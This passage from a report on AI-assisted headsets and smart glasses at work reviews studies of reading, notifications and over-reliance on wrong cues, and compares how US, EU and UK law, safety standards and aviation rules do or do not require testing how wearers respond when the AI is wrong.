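In *Switched Reading*, Fujita, Matsui and colleagues (2026) built a headset reader that can fade out its text and continue aloud from the point the eyes had reached, for example when the wearer starts to walk. Sixteen people tested the switch in virtual reality. They read faster and made fewer eye movements to find their place when the voice started from their gaze position instead of the scroll position. Another 12 people tried the reader while walking.

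The researchers measured reading and preferences, not whether people noticed more around them. Four of the eight people in a pilot test thought the fade from text to speech should take about three seconds. Someone walking at 1.4 metres a second covers about four metres in that time, so a fade designed for comfortable reading is too slow for an approaching forklift. Listening leaves the eyes free but still takes attention. A rule based on walking would also not help a mechanic standing at a bench while the pressure gauge beside it rises.

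Hiding overlays near hazards requires software that recognises the hazard in time. The Duke University system that makes obstructing overlays translucent works only for objects it has already identified. If it missed a hazard, the overlay would keep blocking the view, and a wearer who had learned to rely on the system might assume the way was clear.

### Where and how notifications appear

A headset may also show notifications unrelated to the task, and these often intrude most in the positions where people notice them best. *Five-day research-in-the-wild observation of notifications on smartglasses* (Plabst, Plabst and colleagues, 2025) reviews studies of where to place them. During conversations, wearers found a message in the centre of the view the most urgent and the most intrusive, and one placed on the other person the least intrusive. People who were walking noticed and understood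 messages better at the bottom of the display than at the top or right. Another study recommended the middle or bottom centre for messages that people must notice and the middle or top right for unimportant ones.

The form of a notification matters too. Gao and colleagues describe experiments in which two groups of 12 people followed a progress display near a conversation partner's face. They generally preferred a circular display and reported less distraction with it. Adding sound may make little difference. In a virtual cooking game in Raikwar's dissertation, visual notifications held attention about as well alone as with audio.

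Plabst and colleagues also studied notifications in daily life by having eight people wear Vuzix Z100 glasses for five days. The participants were aged 22 to 29, and seven were graduate students. The glasses showed every phone notification in green text, up to 410 characters long, even when the phone was set to "do not disturb". Logs from seven of the participants recorded an average of 159 notifications a day, 62% of them while the glasses were on.

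Six of the eight participants found notifications more intrusive on the glasses than on the phone. One said, "with the glasses, I felt like I didn't have a choice". Some took the glasses off for complex tasks. Dismissing a message required pressing a button on the frame, which five often couldn't or didn't want to do. A mechanic with both hands on a pipe would have the same problem. But six often preferred the glasses to their phones, partly because checking a phone led them into other apps, and five saw the greatest advantage when their hands were busy.

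The study did not measure errors or missed events, and its participants were not doing safety-critical work. Plabst and colleagues propose four priority levels for messages but have not tested them. Urgent messages would appear in full, high-priority ones as an icon with a short preview, and medium-priority ones as an icon alone, while the rest would stay on the phone. In earlier work that they cite, people had trouble telling medium from high priority, so four levels may be too many. The software that sorts the messages could also misclassify an urgent one and hide it.

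### Warnings and failure training

A general warning that some cues are wrong does not identify which ones. Participants in both search experiments with unreliable arrows had received such a warning but still followed most of the wrong arrows. Warnings appeal to employers because they take almost no time, but on this evidence they cannot replace a cue that people can check.

In failure training, people would use the aid on practice tasks with planted errors and be told after each choice whether it was right. They could learn what the system's mistakes look like and practise finding the right object when the cue is wrong. The indirect evidence is mixed. The screen-based research reviewed in *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* suggests that feedback about an AI's performance can influence people more than the AI's stated confidence does. But in *Engaging with AI*, showing people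 the AI's past performance, which doesn't teach them to recognise its mistakes, probably made them rely on it more, even when it was wrong.

Training could also slow people down or make them reject good cues. People who had seen the live recognition model make errors searched more slowly even when the model was right, probably partly because of its limited camera view.

A first test of failure training could be small. In the toy-block experiment, students accepted 87% of wrong arrows. If training cut that to 60%, a study of about 40 trained and 40 untrained people, each shown one wrong arrow afterwards, would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Researchers would also need to count how many correct arrows each group rejected, and to repeat the test some months later, because workers who rarely meet an error may gradually stop checking again.

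## What must be shown before a headset aid is used at work?

Before a headset aid goes on sale, its maker may have to show that it is electrically safe, does not flicker dangerously and places its images accurately. We know of no general rule in the US, EU or UK that specifically requires anyone to test what wearers do when the AI is wrong, or whether they notice an unexpected hazard. Medical device reviewers can ask for the first of these tests. Employers have broad duties that could lead them to run either test, but they can also meet those duties with paperwork alone.

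### Medical clearance in the United States

Software that analyses medical images doesn't qualify for the US exemption for clinical decision support, as Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) explains. A headset that aligns a CT scan with a patient therefore needs authorisation from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). A headset that only shows written advice may be exempt if the clinician can independently review the basis for it. Under its revised January 2026 guidance, the FDA also considers how urgent the decision is and how much of it the software automates, according to the National Law Review.

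The FDA's *Augmented Reality and Virtual Reality in Medical Devices* lists more than 100 authorised products. Their submission numbers show that all but two went through the 510(k) process, in which a company shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. The company does not have to show that patients do better with a headset than with a monitor. For a surgical headset, the evidence typically covers electrical safety, software, display quality and the distance between the planned and actual positions of an instrument.

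The FDA's page also lists risks that resemble the findings on surgeons, including errors in the displayed location or depth of anatomy, information overload and distraction in the operating room. Whether a company tests how surgeons respond to such errors depends largely on its own risk analysis. The FDA's 2016 guidance on human factors recommends watching at least 15 people from each group of users carry out critical tasks, those in which a mistake could cause serious harm. If the company judges that following a misplaced path could cause serious harm, its test should include such a path.

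A test with 15 people can reveal a common problem but can't rule out a less common one. If all 15 caught a wrong path, the true share of surgeons who would follow it could still be as high as 18% (the upper limit of a one-sided 95% confidence interval). Showing that the share is below 5% at the same confidence level would require 59 people in a row to catch it.

In draft guidance published in January 2025, the FDA recommended that makers of AI devices describe how much of the work the device automates, which overlays the user can turn off, and how those settings could affect decisions. The FDA listed the final version as a lower priority in its guidance plans, along with guidance on what human-factors evidence to submit.

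### Automation bias in the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers, the companies that develop high-risk AI systems, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively (European Commission, *Article 14*). The people responsible must be able to understand the system's limits, override its output, stop it and "remain aware of the possible tendency" to over-rely on it. According to *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025), Article 14 appears to be the first provision of EU law that explicitly mentions a cognitive bias.

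Making users aware of the bias is a weak safeguard for a headset, since even the warned participants in the search experiments followed most wrong arrows. Laux and Ruschemeier expect some providers to treat notifying users as enough to meet the duty, and argue that the law should instead require measures that reduce the bias. They also point out that workload and training, which the employer controls, affect the bias.

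Other articles of the Act require providers to test a high-risk system against measures chosen in advance and to state its accuracy. A provider would therefore have to measure how often the arrow is wrong, but no article specifically requires it to measure how often wearers follow a wrong arrow. Automation bias would also be hard to prove after an accident, because one bad decision seldom shows a pattern. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that experts could examine records such as when people accepted advice.

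These duties have not yet started to apply. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as evaluating workers, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. Types of system already on the market before the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. A private hospital that buys a surgical headset in 2026 could therefore use it for years without Article 14 ever applying.

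Many headset aids will never be high-risk. The 2026 amendments define a safety component to include AI whose failure would endanger health and safety, but not AI that serves only non-safety aspects of user assistance or convenience. An arrow to a box of shoes is probably not a safety component, while a warning about a robot arm probably is. An arrow to an aircraft valve is harder to classify, because a company may sell it as a convenience although a wrong valve could be dangerous. The Act also exempts systems used exclusively for military purposes, such as target cues for soldiers.

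### Machinery

The EU's Machinery Regulation replaces an older directive on 20 January 2027. It could cover a headset sold as a safety component, for example to stop workers from walking into a robot's path, although an ordinary headset is not a machine. The manufacturer would have to assess the risks, including those from foreseeable misuse. If the safety function relied on a machine-learning model that changes its own behaviour, an independent body would also have to check the headset.

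The AI Act's detailed requirements no longer apply directly to machinery. Instead, the European Commission must add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation. These must apply by 2 August 2028. They could include a test of how workers respond to a failed warning, but the legislation does not specify one.

### Employers' duties

Employers have to consider the whole job, including things that a headset manufacturer can't foresee, such as forklift trucks in the aisle.

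US workplace safety rules require employers to assess whether hazards call for protective equipment and to certify the assessment in writing. Workers exposed to flying particles or chemical splashes need suitable eye protection, and smart glasses qualify as eye protection only if they meet the relevant standard. Employers also have a general duty to keep workplaces free of recognised serious hazards.

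The EU's framework directive on safety at work requires employers to evaluate the risks of the equipment they choose and to consult workers before introducing new technology. In the UK, the Management of Health and Safety at Work Regulations 1999 require a "suitable and sufficient" risk assessment, and separate rules cover the suitability of work equipment and protective gear.

None of these laws requires a test of how wearers respond to wrong cues or whether they miss hazards. An employer who knows that headset wearers can miss forklifts would struggle to justify a risk assessment that ignored this, but could respond with a training session or a ban on wearing the headset while walking instead of a test. Practical advice can also overlook the problem. *Smart glasses at work* (McDonald, 2026) gives UK employers seven points to consider, mostly about recording, privacy and discipline, and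 none about attention.

### What the headset standards measure

UL's *Virtual Reality, Augmented Reality and Mixed Reality Technology Equipment* (2025), usually known as UL 8400, is the main North American safety standard for headsets. It covers electrical safety, heat, flicker, motion sickness, strain on the body and how much a headset blocks the wearer's view. It excludes psychological effects. According to the US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC, 2020), a task group working on its collision requirements in 2020 was concerned with people who hit things because the device blocked their sight. A worker who focuses too narrowly on an arrow in the display may also miss a forklift that is in clear view.

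In January 2024, the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) added UL 8400 to the standards that its recognised laboratories can use (UL Solutions, *OSHA Adds UL 8400 to NRTL Program's List of Safety Standards*). A laboratory's mark shows that the equipment passed the standard's tests, but it does not cover the accuracy of the AI.

*Visual performance standards for virtual and augmented reality* (2025) reviews the optical standards. Standards in the IEC 63145 series describe how to measure how much of the real scene a wearer can see through a headset and how much light gets through. For light transmission, UL 8400 refers to conventional eye-protection standards, but the review found that these do not account for the optics that headsets typically use.

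A buyer can use some of these measurements directly. A standard for ordinary displays recommends a contrast of more than 3 to 1 for comfortable reading. A see-through display that adds 500 candelas per square metre exceeds that ratio only against backgrounds darker than 250 candelas per square metre. The workshop wall from the earlier example would be dark enough, but the sunlit concrete would be too bright.

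Chinichian and Palm found no widely adopted standard for testing attentional tunnelling or inattentional blindness in industrial AR. Their checklist for companies includes whether workers can detect hazards while doing a second task. They think factories with moving machinery may need stricter criteria than those being developed for car displays.

### How aviation treats a misleading display

Aviation regulators require much more analysis of failures. A US airworthiness rule for large passenger aircraft (14 CFR 25.1309) requires catastrophic failures to be extremely improbable, which Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) guidance puts at about one in a billion flight hours. The rule covers head-up displays, and their makers must consider the display showing wrong information as well as going blank. A companion rule (25.1302) requires that the crew can do their tasks with the equipment and,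 as far as practicable, manage the errors they make with it. Manufacturers demonstrate this partly through trials with pilots in simulators and aircraft.

An arrow that is right 98% of the time, for a worker who uses it 20 times an hour, is wrong about once every two and a half hours. That would be unacceptable for a cue that could cause a crash, but aviation allows more frequent failures where the harm is small. The same reasoning can apply to a headset. If the cue is wrong with probability *q* and the wearer follows a wrong cue with probability *m*, the chance of acting on a wrong cue in one search is

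*P* = *qm*

If *q* is 2% and *m* is 87%, as it was for the toy-block arrow, *P* is about 1.7%. A better check that cut *m* to 10% would lower *P* to 0.2%. A company that has measured only its model's accuracy knows *q* but not *m*, so it can't calculate the risk.

Aviation is a less useful model for testing whether users miss hazards. We know of no approval rule that requires a test with a surprise obstacle on the runway, although a 1980 simulator experiment found that pilots with a head-up display responded more slowly to one.

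### A warehouse buying glasses in December 2026

Suppose a warehouse in an EU country buys see-through glasses that recognise products and show an arrow pointing to the correct shelf. Forklifts use the same aisles. The glasses do not rate the workers, so they are unlikely to be high-risk under the AI Act.

| Subject | What the law requires | What the company decides |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Equipment that meets EU product rules and suits the work | Which brightness, weight and field of view it needs |
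| Workplace risks | An assessment that covers the new equipment, and action on the risks | Whether to test if wearers notice a forklift |
| Eye protection | Suitable protection wherever a hazard calls for it | Whether to buy protective glasses or a model that fits under goggles |
| Staff | Consultation, safety training and measures to support AI literacy | Whether training includes wrong arrows |
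| Camera images | Compliance with data protection law, probably with an impact assessment | How to limit recording in practice |
| AI accuracy | No minimum | What error rate to accept |
| Wrong arrows | No specific test | Whether to plant errors and count how many workers follow them |

If the company also used the glasses to evaluate how fast people work, the AI Act would probably treat that function as high-risk from December 2027, subject to the exemption for older systems. It would do so because the function monitors workers, not because the arrow might lead someone into a forklift's path.

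A US warehouse would have no general federal duty to support AI literacy. A US hospital buying a surgical headset would need to check that the FDA had authorised it for the intended operation, but could leave most of the accuracy testing to the manufacturer. It would still have to decide who may use the headset, how much practice they need and when they must take an X-ray to check the displayed path.

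### Should failure tests be compulsory?

The best reason to require tests with wrong cues is that when an arrow is rarely wrong, over-relying on it hardly changes average accuracy, so ordinary use does not reveal the problem. Manufacturers are also better placed than buyers to run these tests, because they know which objects their model confuses and can spread the cost of one study over many customers.

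Cost is a reasonable objection to missed-hazard tests in particular, because each person can be surprised only once and researchers therefore need separate groups with and without the headset. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in missed hazards from 25% to 50%, they would need about 58 people in each group. Detecting a rise from 25% to 35% would take about 330 in each. Wrong-cue tests are cheaper because one group can be enough and some people can usefully see more than one error.

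AI models also change often, so repeating a study after every update would be impractical. The FDA already lets companies get advance approval for planned changes to AI devices. A similar arrangement could require a new test with wearers only when an update changes the display or the kinds of mistakes the model makes.

Critics can also fairly call such tests unrealistic. The aid makes errors much more often in a short test than at work, which may keep volunteers alert, so a good result would not guarantee safe use. A bad result is more informative, because people who follow wrong arrows in a short test despite a warning are unlikely to become more careful after months of correct arrows.

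A badly chosen test could make headsets worse. If companies had to show only that wearers reject wrong cues, they could pass by making wearers doubt every cue. Laux and Ruschemeier have a similar worry that providers may encourage people to overcorrect under the AI Act. A test should also count the correct cues that wearers reject and measure how long wearers take.

The last objection is that further testing could harm patients by delaying good systems. Surgeons in the Shanghai trial, for example, placed screws more accurately with a headset than freehand. Industry groups also object to overlapping rules. MedTech Europe's *Smarter regulation, not deregulation* argues that a separate AI assessment for cancer-detection software would duplicate existing work "without adding a single meaningful patient safety check". That argument applies to a second approval process, but it has little force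 against adding a wrong-cue test to the existing one, in which companies already have to test their devices with users.

The EU has an opportunity to do this. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) describes a Commission proposal to make medical device law the main framework for AI in devices. The European Parliament aims to vote on its position early in 2027 (Council of the EU, 2026).

The case for compulsory tests is strongest where a wrong cue could injure someone and the wearer has little chance of noticing the error, as when a headset shows a surgeon where to drill in a patient whose usual anatomical landmarks are missing. The case is weak for an arrow that directs a warehouse worker to an item, because a barcode scan catches most wrong items, though it doesn't protect a worker who fails to notice a forklift. Since nobody yet knows what pass mark would be reasonable, regulators could start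 by requiring manufacturers to run the tests and publish the results, so that buyers could compare products.
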